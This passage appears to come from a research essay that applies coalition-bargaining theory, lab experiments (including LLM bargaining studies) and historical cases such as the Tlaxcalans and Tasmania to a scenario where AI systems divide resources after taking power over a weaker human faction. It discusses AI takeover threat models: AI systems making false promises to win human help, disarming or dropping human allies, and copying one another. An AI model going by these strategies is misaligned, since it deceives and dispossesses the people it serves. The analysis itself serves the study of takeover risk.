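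*Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* extends the result to committees in general, whatever each member's chance of proposing. A party's long-run share then equals its chance of proposing. Suppose that X, Y and H have one vote each and that a unit loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay. If H makes one proposal in ten, it gets a third of the spoils on average in Baron and Ferejohn's game but a tenth in the repeated game. If H makes one proposal in a hundred, its shares are about 5% and 1% respectively. A slow human faction would therefore do worse when the parties keep voting than when one vote settles the matter.

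### Why selfish parties might share equally

The prediction changes if extra units are worth less to a party that already has many. Suppose each party's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share. The table compares three arrangements that all give each party 33⅓ units per round on average.

| Arrangement | Steady share that would be equally good |
|---|---|
| One party takes everything, chosen at random each round | 11 units |
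| Two parties take 50 each, chosen at random each round | 22 units |
| All three share equally | 33 units |

Such parties would give up a lot to avoid taking turns. A proposer can make a division safer by giving the third party a decent share, because rivals then have to offer that party more to win it over.

Battaglini and Palfrey (2006), in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics*, computed an equilibrium for three parties whose satisfaction levels off much faster than this. Once those parties reached a nearly equal division, they kept it 98% of the time. When satisfaction rose in direct proportion to a party's share, the parties took turns getting almost everything, as Kalandrakis predicts. Neither calculation assumes that the parties care about fairness.

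### Three students and sixty units

Battaglini and Palfrey then tested the repeated game with 57 Princeton students, in groups of three that divided 60 units in each round. Every member entered a proposal, a computer picked one at random, and the group voted between it and the default. A die roll then decided whether the game continued. Most groups faced a 75% chance of continuing, for an average of four rounds. In one session the chance was 83%, for an average of six.

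In three sessions, members could propose any division in whole units.

| Result | 75% chance of continuing (24 students) | 83% chance of continuing (12 students) |
|---|---|---|
| One member got nearly everything | 26% of rounds | 11% of rounds |
| Two members shared most of it | 64% | 45% |
| All three shared about equally | 10% | 43% |
| A pair's deal survived the next round | 35% of the time | 56% of the time |
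| An equal division survived the next round | 42% of the time | 88% of the time |

These results are some of the best evidence that an empty core can cause instability in practice. In the shorter games, about two-thirds of pairs' deals did not survive the next round, most often because one member had found a different partner. However, students did not usually take everything when they proposed, and equal divisions became common and durable when the game was likely to last longer. Only 12 students played the longer version, so the difference between the two columns needs more evidence.

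The other two sessions limited the possible divisions and had a 75% chance of continuing. In one set of games, a group could only split the money equally among all its members or between two of them, who got 30 units each. Pairs took the money in 92% of rounds, and the same pair kept it in the next round 78% of the time. This is more than twice the rate in games with the same chance of continuing but no limit on offers.

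The limit probably explains much of this difference. An excluded member could offer a new partner 30 units but never 35, so neither member of the winning pair would gain by switching. The three even splits between pairs are also von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set for three equal parties. Because the experiment imposed the convention that allies share equally, its results suggest that such a convention could make coalitions last longer, but not that parties would adopt one by themselves.

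In another set of games, the choices were an equal split or 30 units for one member and 15 for each of the others. Two members always prefer the equal split, so no majority wants to abandon it. Once groups had an equal split, they kept it 94% of the time in these games, compared with only 51% when the alternative was an even split between two members. The students' willingness to share equally therefore depended heavily on whether a majority could gain by doing something else.

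### Coalitions that last

Later experiments point to other reasons for coalitions to last. David Baron, Renee Bowen and Salvatore Nunnari repeated the game with no limits on offers and let some groups exchange messages. Without communication, most divisions included all three members, and fewer than a third went to minimum winning coalitions. Private messages raised that share to nearly half, while public messages almost eliminated minimum winning coalitions. Lasting coalitions were more common with either kind of message than with none.

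In their online appendix, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2017) count a division as universal if every member gets at least 10 of the 60 units. A split of 40, 10 and 10 counts, so these figures measure how often groups left someone out, not how often they shared equally.

Agranov, Tergiman and Christopher Cotton compared two ways of choosing who proposes. In one game, chance picked a new proposer in every round. In the other, a proposer stayed in charge as long as a majority supported it. The standard theory predicts the same outcomes in both, but the groups behaved very differently:

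- When chance chose the proposer, most groups divided the money equally among everyone.
- When proposers could stay, they often held power for a long time and took larger shares. Slightly over half of the coalitions were minimum winning ones, and the same partners tended to stay together with the same shares.

Members in both games rewarded loyalty and punished earlier slights, although the standard prediction depends on the assumption that they do neither. An empty core therefore doesn't prevent a small group from holding power for many rounds if its members expect to gain more from a lasting partnership than from the next attractive offer. In the strong case, D might keep H as a partner for this reason, but it might equally well keep A and leave the humans with nothing.

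Nunnari also studied the repeated game with a veto player, where the only core division gives that player everything. The veto player's share rose gradually, and divisions that gave that player most of the money were stable. This is further evidence that the core matters, since groups move toward its one division even when they start far from it.

### Free negotiation among three musicians

Laboratory rules limit who can speak, when parties vote and how many offers each can make. Szopa (2014) removed most of these limits in *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem*. Trainees on negotiation courses took the roles of a singer, a pianist and a drummer who could perform alone, in pairs or as a trio. They had 20 minutes to prepare and 40 minutes to negotiate, and Szopa encouraged them to meet in pairs without the third person.

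| Who performs | Earnings in francs |
|---|---|
| Singer alone | 200 |
| Pianist alone | 300 |
| Drummer alone | 0 |
| Singer and pianist | 800 |
| Pianist and drummer | 650 |
| Singer and drummer | 500 |
| All three | 950 |

The core is empty because the three shares would have to total at least 975 francs (half of 800 + 650 + 500) to keep any pair from leaving, and the trio earns only 950.

More than 80% of the negotiations nevertheless ended in an agreement among all three. In about 90% of these, a pair had formed a coalition earlier. The negotiations that didn't end in a three-way agreement were split about evenly between a coalition of two and no coalition. Signs of the empty core therefore appeared during the bargaining but rarely in the final result.

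Szopa's explanation is that everyone feared being left out. Each musician could have hoped for more in a pair, but a trio was safer. The drummer benefited most, because the weakest player is the easiest to tempt with a small offer and both others want to recruit them. In a pair, the drummer could expect about 175 francs, the singer 325 and the pianist 475, because at these shares nobody prefers one partner to another. The average three-way deal gave the drummer 215, the singer 310 and the pianist 425.

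On these averages, the singer and pianist got 735 francs between them but could have earned 800 as a pair. Under the strict definition, they could block the agreement, but in most groups they didn't.

The experiment is only a rough guide to dividing spoils, because the trio earned 150 francs more than the best pair. A pair that broke away lost about 32% of the total on average, just short of the one-third loss that would have made a stable division possible. When a pair can break away and still take all of a fixed prize, it has much less reason to include the third party. Szopa also doesn't report how many groups took part.

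### Language models that choose their groups

Much research on language models in strategic games has involved two players or fixed groups. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 trials in which models could choose their own groups.

Six agents took part in the main trials, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They had to form groups to answer questions that called for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its group or join another, and one agent could move. A trial ended when no agent chose to move or after 30 rounds.

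Guo and colleagues called the result stable if no single agent preferred a different group. They compared several ways of making the choice, running 400 trials of each.

| How the agents were assigned or chose | Stable results |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
| Direct question about which group the agent prefers | 41.8% |
| Each agent takes the largest immediate gain | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
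| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Guided comparison of skills, expected results and coordination costs | 73.2% |

Guidance seems to have improved results mainly by making agents' answers more consistent. When Guo and colleagues repeated a question, agents gave the same answer 86% of the time with guidance and 64% without it. In one unstable trial, an agent kept joining and leaving the same group because its preferences were inconsistent. Better models might avoid this kind of instability, but better reasoning couldn't get rid of an empty core, where each switch benefits everyone who makes it.

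The agents also could not offer one another larger shares to change sides, because a formula set each group's value from its members' skills, subtracted a penalty for coordination, and divided the rest equally. The stability test covered only moves by one agent at a time, but several parties moving together can upset a division of spoils.

The formula also gives agents a reason to work alone. With the skill scores that Guo and colleagues report, every agent would get at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any pair. Each agent should therefore prefer to be alone, which makes the arrangement with six separate agents stable. The 73.2% figure measures how often the models' stated preferences settled down, and it is little evidence of whether they would agree on how to share something they all wanted.

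### Language models that vote on a division

Very few experiments have had language models divide a contested prize by majority vote. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates coalition talks between Belgian parties, but its agents negotiate a policy programme instead of dividing money. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes closer. Ali had a single model take the part of three negotiators and told each to do as well as it could for the group it spoke for. One of the three picked the final offer from a fixed menu, and then they all voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

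Ali tested majority rule and unanimity with GPT-4.1. In 12 games, the groups' interests conflicted, but the options included one compromise that would benefit everyone. Each game had two versions, and the final proposer could see the messages sent with earlier offers in only one of them.

| Rule | Offers that passed | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 of 24 | Each deal left one group worse off than with no deal |
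| Unanimity | 2 of 24 | Both deals benefited everyone |

Majority rule led the models to exclude someone from every deal they reached, although a compromise was available. This fits the size principle, since the proposer didn't need the third vote. Requiring unanimity protected the weaker side but usually left everyone with the fallback.

In a second set of games, Ali used the model Qwen3-Next-80B and required unanimity. One game shows the conflict clearly.

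| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the second group asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The second group voted no, so everyone received the fallback. Under majority rule, the same votes would have passed the offer. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the party at risk of a loss asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but only 6 games ended with one. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each option, the number rose to 31. Before that, the proposer had failed to choose plans that could pass, even though it could see all the payoffs.

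More capable systems may not fail in this way. A better proposer would offer a compromise when it needed all three votes, but it would also recognise when two votes were enough to exclude someone. Better reasoning would therefore help H only when the others needed H's consent.

The groups also couldn't transfer points to one another under the menus they were given. In the game above, the proposer's plan was worth 181 points in total and the second group's was worth 169. If the proposer could have given 25 of its 77 points to the second group and 1 to the third, the payoffs would have been 51, 58 and 72. Every group would have received at least as many points as under the second group's plan. AI systems with transferable resources could make deals of this kind, though a majority could also use transfers to recruit new partners against the old ones.

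Ali's games don't show whether a majority would stay together, because each ends after one vote. A better test would let several models with different goals repeatedly divide a fixed prize, make private offers, and vote against the existing division. Researchers could then see whether the winning coalition kept changing and whether it ever included the weakest model.

### Fairness, risk and the habits of people

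Experiments with people are a useful guide to AI systems only to the extent that people and AI systems act for similar reasons. Some of the experiments suggest that people acted for reasons that AI systems with other goals might not share. Yves Breitmoser and Jonathan Tan had people play two games that would give the same incentives to anyone who cared only about money. People behaved quite differently in the two games, apparently because their generosity depended on whether they already had as much as they expected.

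Ideas about who deserves the money can also change the result. In an experiment by Merkel and Vanberg, people earned a prize by answering quiz questions and then divided it. Even under majority rule, few tried to form a minimum winning coalition, and most proposals fell between an equal split and one based on the points each person had earned. If AI systems accepted a similar norm about who deserves what, it might favour the humans who had owned the resources. But in the experiment, the people who had earned the prize also voted on how to divide it.

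*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* reports that an important fraction of people reject offers below an equal share. Self-interest alone could explain this, because a patient party in Baron and Ferejohn's game can expect an equal share by voting no and so should reject anything less. Fairness is a more natural explanation when people reject these offers even though delay is costly, or when proposers offer more than they need to.

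The Princeton students' votes give little support to the idea that they shared out of kindness. When the choices were limited, they voted for the option that gave them more immediate money 96% of the time. When they chose between 30 units in a pair and 20 in an equal split, 86% of votes were for the 30. With no limits on offers, selfish votes were less common, making up 92% in the shorter games and 83% in the longer ones. However, some members who gave up immediate money may have been looking ahead. Battaglini and Palfrey concluded that a dislike of uneven payments explained the equal divisions better than a concern for others.

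AI systems could share that motive without sharing any human values. A system that needed a modest, reliable supply of computing power might support a steady division because it would lose a lot by being left out even occasionally. But a system that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and valued each one equally, would lack that reason, since it would accept a one-in-three chance of 100 units as readily as a certain 33⅓. We would therefore need to know how AI systems value additional resources before using the students' equal splits to predict how those systems would divide resources.

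Even the more encouraging results might not apply to a very weak human faction. Every participant in these experiments could help turn a losing coalition into a winning one, which H cannot do in the weak case. The losers also kept their votes, so they could try again in the next round. AI systems that could disarm a losing party would face the risks of expulsion that Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin describe. These experiments don't test how people or language models would respond to those risks.

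## What a weaker party must contribute to be included

Every participant in those experiments had a vote that someone else might need. A weak AI system or a human faction may not have such a vote, and the main views differ on when such a party is worth a share. In the five-party example, A, B, C and D have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, and the human faction H has 1 in the weak case or 2.5 in the strong case. With 1 unit, H is a null player. With 2.5 units, it is pivotal when it joins D alone and when it joins A, B and C together.

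### Measuring who completes a majority

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, quantified this idea. When parties join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal party is the one whose joining makes the coalition a winning one. A party's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

In the strong case, D is pivotal if it joins second, third or fourth. One to three other parties have then already joined. They can't win without D, because that would take all four, but they have a majority once D joins. D is equally likely to join in any of the five positions, so its index is 3/5, or 0.6.

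H is pivotal when D joins first and H second, or when D joins last and H fourth. Each case has a probability of 1/5 × 1/4, or 1/20, so H's index is 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.1 for A, B and C, so H has the same index as C despite having half its power.

The next table shows the index as H's power grows and the other parties' power stays the same.

| H's power | H | A | B and C, each | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
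| Below 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Between 2 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Between 4 and 6 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

H gains nothing by growing from 2.5 to 3.5, but when it reaches just over 4, A becomes a null player. A is as strong as before, but A and D together no longer have a majority. A weak AI system can therefore lose its value as an ally because a human faction has become stronger.

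Small parties do best when the large ones balance each other. Shapley and Shubik noted that when two equally large shareholders face many small ones, the small ones have more power per share. Suppose two AI systems have 4 units of power each, three human factions have 1 each, and 6 units are enough to win. The factions have 27% of the units but 40% of the Shapley-Shubik power index. Shapley and Shubik thought such a situation was probably very unstable. The two large parties could join forces and shut out everyone else.

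The index measures how often a party completes a majority, not how large a share others will offer it. In the strong case, for example, the average shares in Baron and Ferejohn's model are more equal than the index values. *Noncooperative Bargaining in Apex Games and the Kernel* (Montero, 1999) shows that these averages stay the same whether the parties propose equally often or D proposes three times as often as each of the others. When D proposes more often, the others invite it less often, and the two effects cancel out.

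### Why D might pay H very little

Game theorists call the strong case an *apex game*. The major player needs only one partner, so it can make the minor players compete to be that partner.

Suppose A, B, C and H don't trust one another enough to unite. If A offers to join D for 30 units, H can offer to join for 20. C can then ask for 10, and so on, because each of them prefers a little to nothing. D then ends up with almost everything, as Oliver (1980) points out in *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*. H is still pivotal, but D can get the same help from A, B or C.

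If A, B, C and H could really unite and take 25 units each, none of them, including H, would join D for less than 25. Theories of apex games therefore mostly predict that D gets between 50 and 75 units when it forms a pair.

But the floor also gives D an easy way to break up the union. D can offer one party 26 units instead of 25, and the other three then get nothing. A party gains by accepting if it expects the others to stay, and gains nothing by staying if it expects one of them to leave, because the union needs all four. Oliver recognised this as a prisoner's dilemma.

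Theorists disagree about which coalition will form. Some of the models that Montero reviews predict only pairs of the major player and one minor player, and others predict only the union of the minor players. In one model that predicts the union, by Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, the minor players stay together because they expect to lose by leaving. If one of them joined the major player, the major player would soon bring in more partners, and the one that left would end up with less than an equal share of the union's prize.

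### What could hold the weaker parties together?

Oliver tested the dilemma with 18 groups of three students, who played the minor players in a four-player version. The prize was $2.70 in each of nine rounds, so a union of all three students paid them 90 cents each. An assistant played the major player and followed fixed instructions, offering one student an even split of $1.35 each and approaching a different student in the next round. A group that always accepted these offers would have averaged 45 cents per student per round, but the union formed in only 20% of rounds.

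In half of the groups, the students could also anonymously impose fines of up to 90 cents on one another after each round, at no cost to themselves. In those groups, the union formed in 62% of rounds. The groups that united most often weren't the ones that imposed the most fines, apparently because those that learned to cooperate early had little need for them. Nearly half of the students who could fine each other said they felt sorry for the major player, and none of the others did.

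A, B, C and H would similarly need a way to penalize any member that deserted. AI systems might do this with binding contracts, or by each handing over resources that it would lose if it left. If A, B and C could bind one another but not H, D would have good reason to approach H first. If H joined D, it would get slightly more than its share of the union, but it would depend entirely on D once A, B and C had lost.

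*Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) gives fuller results for the experiment on the strong case, in which one player had three votes and four had one each. The table shows the average shares in minimum winning coalitions, converted to a prize of 100 units.

| Coalition | Theory | New players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player proposes to a weak one | Strong 86, weak 14 | Strong 72, weak 28 | Strong 67, weak 33 |
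| Weak player proposes to the strong one | Strong 43, weak 57 | Strong 53, weak 47 | Strong 48, weak 52 |
| Weak player proposes to the other weak ones | Proposer 57, others 14 each | Proposer 32, best-paid partner 24 | Proposer 33, best-paid partner 22 |

When the strong player proposed, its partner got about twice as much as the theory predicts. The two earned about the same amount per vote, but the strong player took far more money overall. Only nine people played the strong role, so these figures are rough.

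Weak players rarely united. When one of them proposed a minimum winning coalition, it chose the strong player more than 70% of the time, although the theory predicts 25%. Fréchette and colleagues think this is because satisfying one person's sense of fairness costs less than satisfying three people's. In another version of the experiment, the strong player could keep only a third of its share, as if it had to pay two colleagues. It would accept a weak player's invitation only for more than 70% of the prize, and weak players chose it only about 40% of the time.

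Players in the experiment voted according to their own shares and showed almost no concern for anyone who got nothing, so H has little reason to hope for sympathy from the winners.

*Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) reports a similar result when three people could bargain however they liked. Players with more bargaining power earned more only when they could credibly threaten to form a smaller coalition that left out a weaker player. D's advantage in the strong case comes from the same threat.

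In some experiments, however, weaker players were included more often than the strongest one. In an old experiment with a board game, the strongest of three players was in the winning pair only 29% of the time, compared with about 86% for each of the others. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues found the same pattern in a laboratory and on two online platforms (*Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, 2021). Their players held 4, 3 and 2 units of resources, and any two could win together. The player with 4 asked for more, and the other two, expecting this, approached each other first.

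This could help H, because C might ask D for a third of the spoils while H asked for a fifth. But it would help only if C didn't notice that its extra power made it no more useful to D. An AI system that could work out the index would probably ask for less.

### Divided humans and copied AI systems

People would lose much of this bargaining power if they didn't act as one party. Suppose that in the strong case H splits into two factions with 1.25 units each. D now needs both factions to win without any of A, B or C, while A, B and C together need only one faction to win without D. The combined index of the two factions is 0.067, down from 0.1. With three equal factions, it is 0.043. The factions would also compete to join A, B and C, which would further reduce the share they could demand.

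An unequal split can be worse for the smaller side. If one faction has 2.3 units and the other 0.2, the larger keeps the whole 0.1 and the smaller is a null player, meaning it adds nothing to any coalition it joins. A powerful government might therefore lose nothing by bargaining without its weaker allies.

A weak AI system has a different problem, because other parties might be able to copy it. If A's 3 units of power come from its skill and D obtains a copy, D would have 13 of 27.5 units in the strong case, just short of a majority. A second copy would give D 16 of 30.5 units, which is a majority without any partners. If A's power comes from the hardware it controls, a copy of its software would add much less power.

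More generally, if D can replace what a partner does by using r units, it has no reason to give that partner more than r. A party's share therefore depends on how hard it is to replace as well as on how much it contributes. People are harder to copy than AI systems, but that protects them only if machines can't do the same work another way.

### Hardware, information, labour and legal title

So far, power has meant the ability to help impose a division by force. A party might also have something else that the winners want. Its inclusion then depends on whether they would still value that thing after taking the resources.

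Control of hardware is the contribution closest to force. People guard data centres, run power stations and make chips, so before the capture they can cut off one AI system or supply another. They keep this control only if they can still shut the machines down afterwards. Suppose that in the strong case H loses hardware worth 0.6 of its 2.5 units. If the fighting destroys that hardware, or if A takes it, then A, B and C have a majority by themselves and H becomes a null player. If D takes it, H is still pivotal, because D and H together have as much power as before. So who takes the hardware can matter more to H than how much is taken.

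Information about other parties' plans is valuable mainly before the capture. If H knows that A and D are about to expel everyone else, B and C should be willing to give H something in return for a warning. But once H has warned them, they can refuse to give it anything. H could ask for its reward first, but B and C can't judge what the information is worth until they have heard it. H would do better with a continuing source, such as records that only its staff can read, although that also loses its value once nobody is plotting.

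People could still contribute labour for a time after AI systems had taken over factories and mines. The systems might need people to repair machines, and those people could stop work. Their pay could never exceed the cost of a robot that did the job equally well. If that cost fell from 10 units to 1, so would the most they could demand.

A human owner's legal title is useful to AI systems while courts and banks enforce it, because the owner can transfer a building by signature, without a fight. Once they stop enforcing it, title has value only if AI systems still respect it, perhaps because each fears being the next to lose its property. Title may also serve as evidence when two AI systems dispute the same building. But for that they need only the owner's signature, so they have no reason to let the owner keep anything after signing.

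### When a human ally becomes a liability

Kokotajlo expects human allies to become a liability mainly because AI systems would gain power faster than people. If the AI systems' power in the strong case grew by 30% a year and H's by 5%, H would become a null player after just over a year. If the AI systems' power grew by only 10% a year, this would take almost five years.

A null player is useless but not yet a liability. To be a liability, H must reduce its ally's chance of winning. Suppose D wins with probability p if it keeps H and q if it doesn't, and has promised H a share of s units. D does better to drop H if

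100q > (100 − s)p.

If p is 90% and q is 60%, H is worth up to 33 units to D. If q is 85% instead, H is worth fewer than 6. Kokotajlo suggested that p could fall below q because an AI system might fight better if it didn't have to worry about harming people. If protecting H lowered p to 80% while q stayed at 85%, D would want to drop H even if H asked for nothing.

His claim is most plausible, then, when people add little to their ally's strength, protecting them takes a lot of resources, and nobody else would punish the ally for abandoning them. It is weaker if people control something the AI system can't replace, or if H's presence protects D from its other rivals, as it does in the strong case when expelled parties lose their power for good.

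Kokotajlo also expected AI systems to win human support by making false promises. The AI system would then benefit from human help but have no reason to give H a share in return, unless H kept control of something until it received that share.

### The Tlaxcalans after Cortés

The Tlaxcalans are the most encouraging example of a weaker party that joined a conqueror. They were long-standing enemies of the Aztecs and fought beside Hernán Cortés until the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards at the final siege, so he could hardly have won without his many thousands of indigenous allies.

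Gibson, in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, notes that Cortés and his fellow conquerors already described Tlaxcala as a province apart from the rest of the country. Tlaxcala kept its own council, but the Spanish were slow to honour what the Tlaxcalans believed they had won. In 1562 the council was still insisting that Cortés had promised them several towns and relief from all tribute.

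To get even part of this, the Tlaxcalans had to keep reminding Spanish monarchs of their loyalty for centuries. Around 1552 the council commissioned a large painted history of the alliance, which *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* describes as part of the council's campaign to win privileges from King Charles V. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a collection of royal concessions to the Tlaxcalans that dates from between 1732 and 1808.

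Tlaxcala's military help was most valuable before 1521, but Tlaxcalans remained useful afterward by helping New Spain expand to the north and south, according to Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions*. This probably helped Tlaxcala keep its status, as did its ability to bypass local officials and appeal to a king who wanted loyal subjects in a distant colony.

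A human faction that helped D win might have neither advantage. Spain needed people to farm, fight and pay tribute, but AI systems might not need people for anything. The faction would also have no equivalent of Spain's king to complain to, unless other AI systems were strong enough to make D keep its word and had a reason to.

### Native nations between European empires

In eastern North America, some Native nations did well for decades by not committing to either of two rival empires. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made agreements with both the French and the English. For most of the next six decades they stayed largely neutral, trading with both empires and receiving diplomatic gifts from them. Neither empire wanted to push them into an alliance with the other.

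This ended when Britain defeated France, which gave up its claims on the North American mainland in 1763. The British commander Jeffery Amherst had already cut back on gifts because he no longer thought he much needed Native goodwill. In the example's terms, only one of two similarly strong large parties remained, so the smaller parties could no longer complete a majority.

Native nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio country could still do a lot of damage. In 1763 they rose against the British and captured several forts. The British government returned to a more generous policy and tried to stop colonists from settling west of the Appalachians. But this protection lasted only as long as Britain was there to enforce it. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it handed over the lands of its Native allies in a treaty that didn't mention them.

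These nations could buy guns and learn European ways of fighting, which helped them keep up for generations. People might not be able to keep up with AI systems this way, so a balance that lasted 60 years in North America might last only a few years or months. But humans would start out in control of the machines their rivals ran on, an advantage the Haudenosaunee lacked.

### The Berlin Conference

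Between November 1884 and February 1885, representatives of 14 governments met in Berlin to discuss trade and territorial claims in Africa. No African government took part. The conference mainly set rules for trade and for new claims on the coast, although it is famous for dividing up the continent. The European powers drew most of the borders in later agreements with one another. The conference is still a clear case of rivals settling their differences in a way that harmed people who had no part in the talks, as Ruthenis expects AI systems to do.

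King Leopold II of Belgium had no large army or navy, but he was one of the biggest winners in the colonial division of Africa. He won recognition of his claim to the vast Congo basin because each great power preferred him to a stronger rival as its owner, and because he promised to keep it open to everyone's trade. He owned it personally until 1908, when an international outcry about atrocities there led the Belgian state to take it over. A weak party can therefore receive a share when the strong ones can't agree on which of them should have it. An AI system too weak to threaten anyone might be a more natural choice for this role than a human faction, if the other systems could deal with it more easily.

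African rulers did have something the Europeans wanted, which was their consent. Leopold's agents and others collected treaties with local chiefs and used them as evidence against rival European claims. The treaties rarely protected the chiefs, because no court would enforce their side of the bargain. Ethiopia fared much better because it could fight. It bought modern weapons from competing European suppliers, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent until Italy conquered it in 1936.

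The comparison with AI systems is weakest in the size of the prize. For Britain, France and Germany, African territory was worth much less than what they could lose in a war in Europe, so they had good reason to compromise. AI systems dividing most of the world's resources would have much more to gain from breaking a deal.

### Tasmania

British colonists began to settle Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. The colonists wanted land for sheep, and convicts supplied much of their labour. No rival empire was close enough to offer the Aboriginal Tasmanians an alliance, and they had almost nothing the colonists needed except the land.

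Negotiation was more feasible than Assadi suggested on AXRP. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to stop fighting and leave, and about 200 went into exile on Flinders Island. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. By 1847 only 47 people remained in the settlement.

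The Tasmanians killed around 200 colonists, and while they were still fighting, the government had a reason to make them promises. Once they had left their land, the government had little reason to keep those promises. A human faction that gave up its weapons or hardware in return for a future share would take the same risk.

Seal hunters on islands near Tasmania took Aboriginal women, many of them by force, and relied on their skill at hunting and gathering food. Many of today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from these women, although people have often claimed that the Tasmanians died out. The women's work was valuable, but most of them could not withhold it or leave, so they had little power to bargain over what they received for it.

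Humans would start from a much stronger position than the Tasmanians did, because they own the hardware and write the laws. But those advantages would give humans bargaining power only while they could still use them to refuse.
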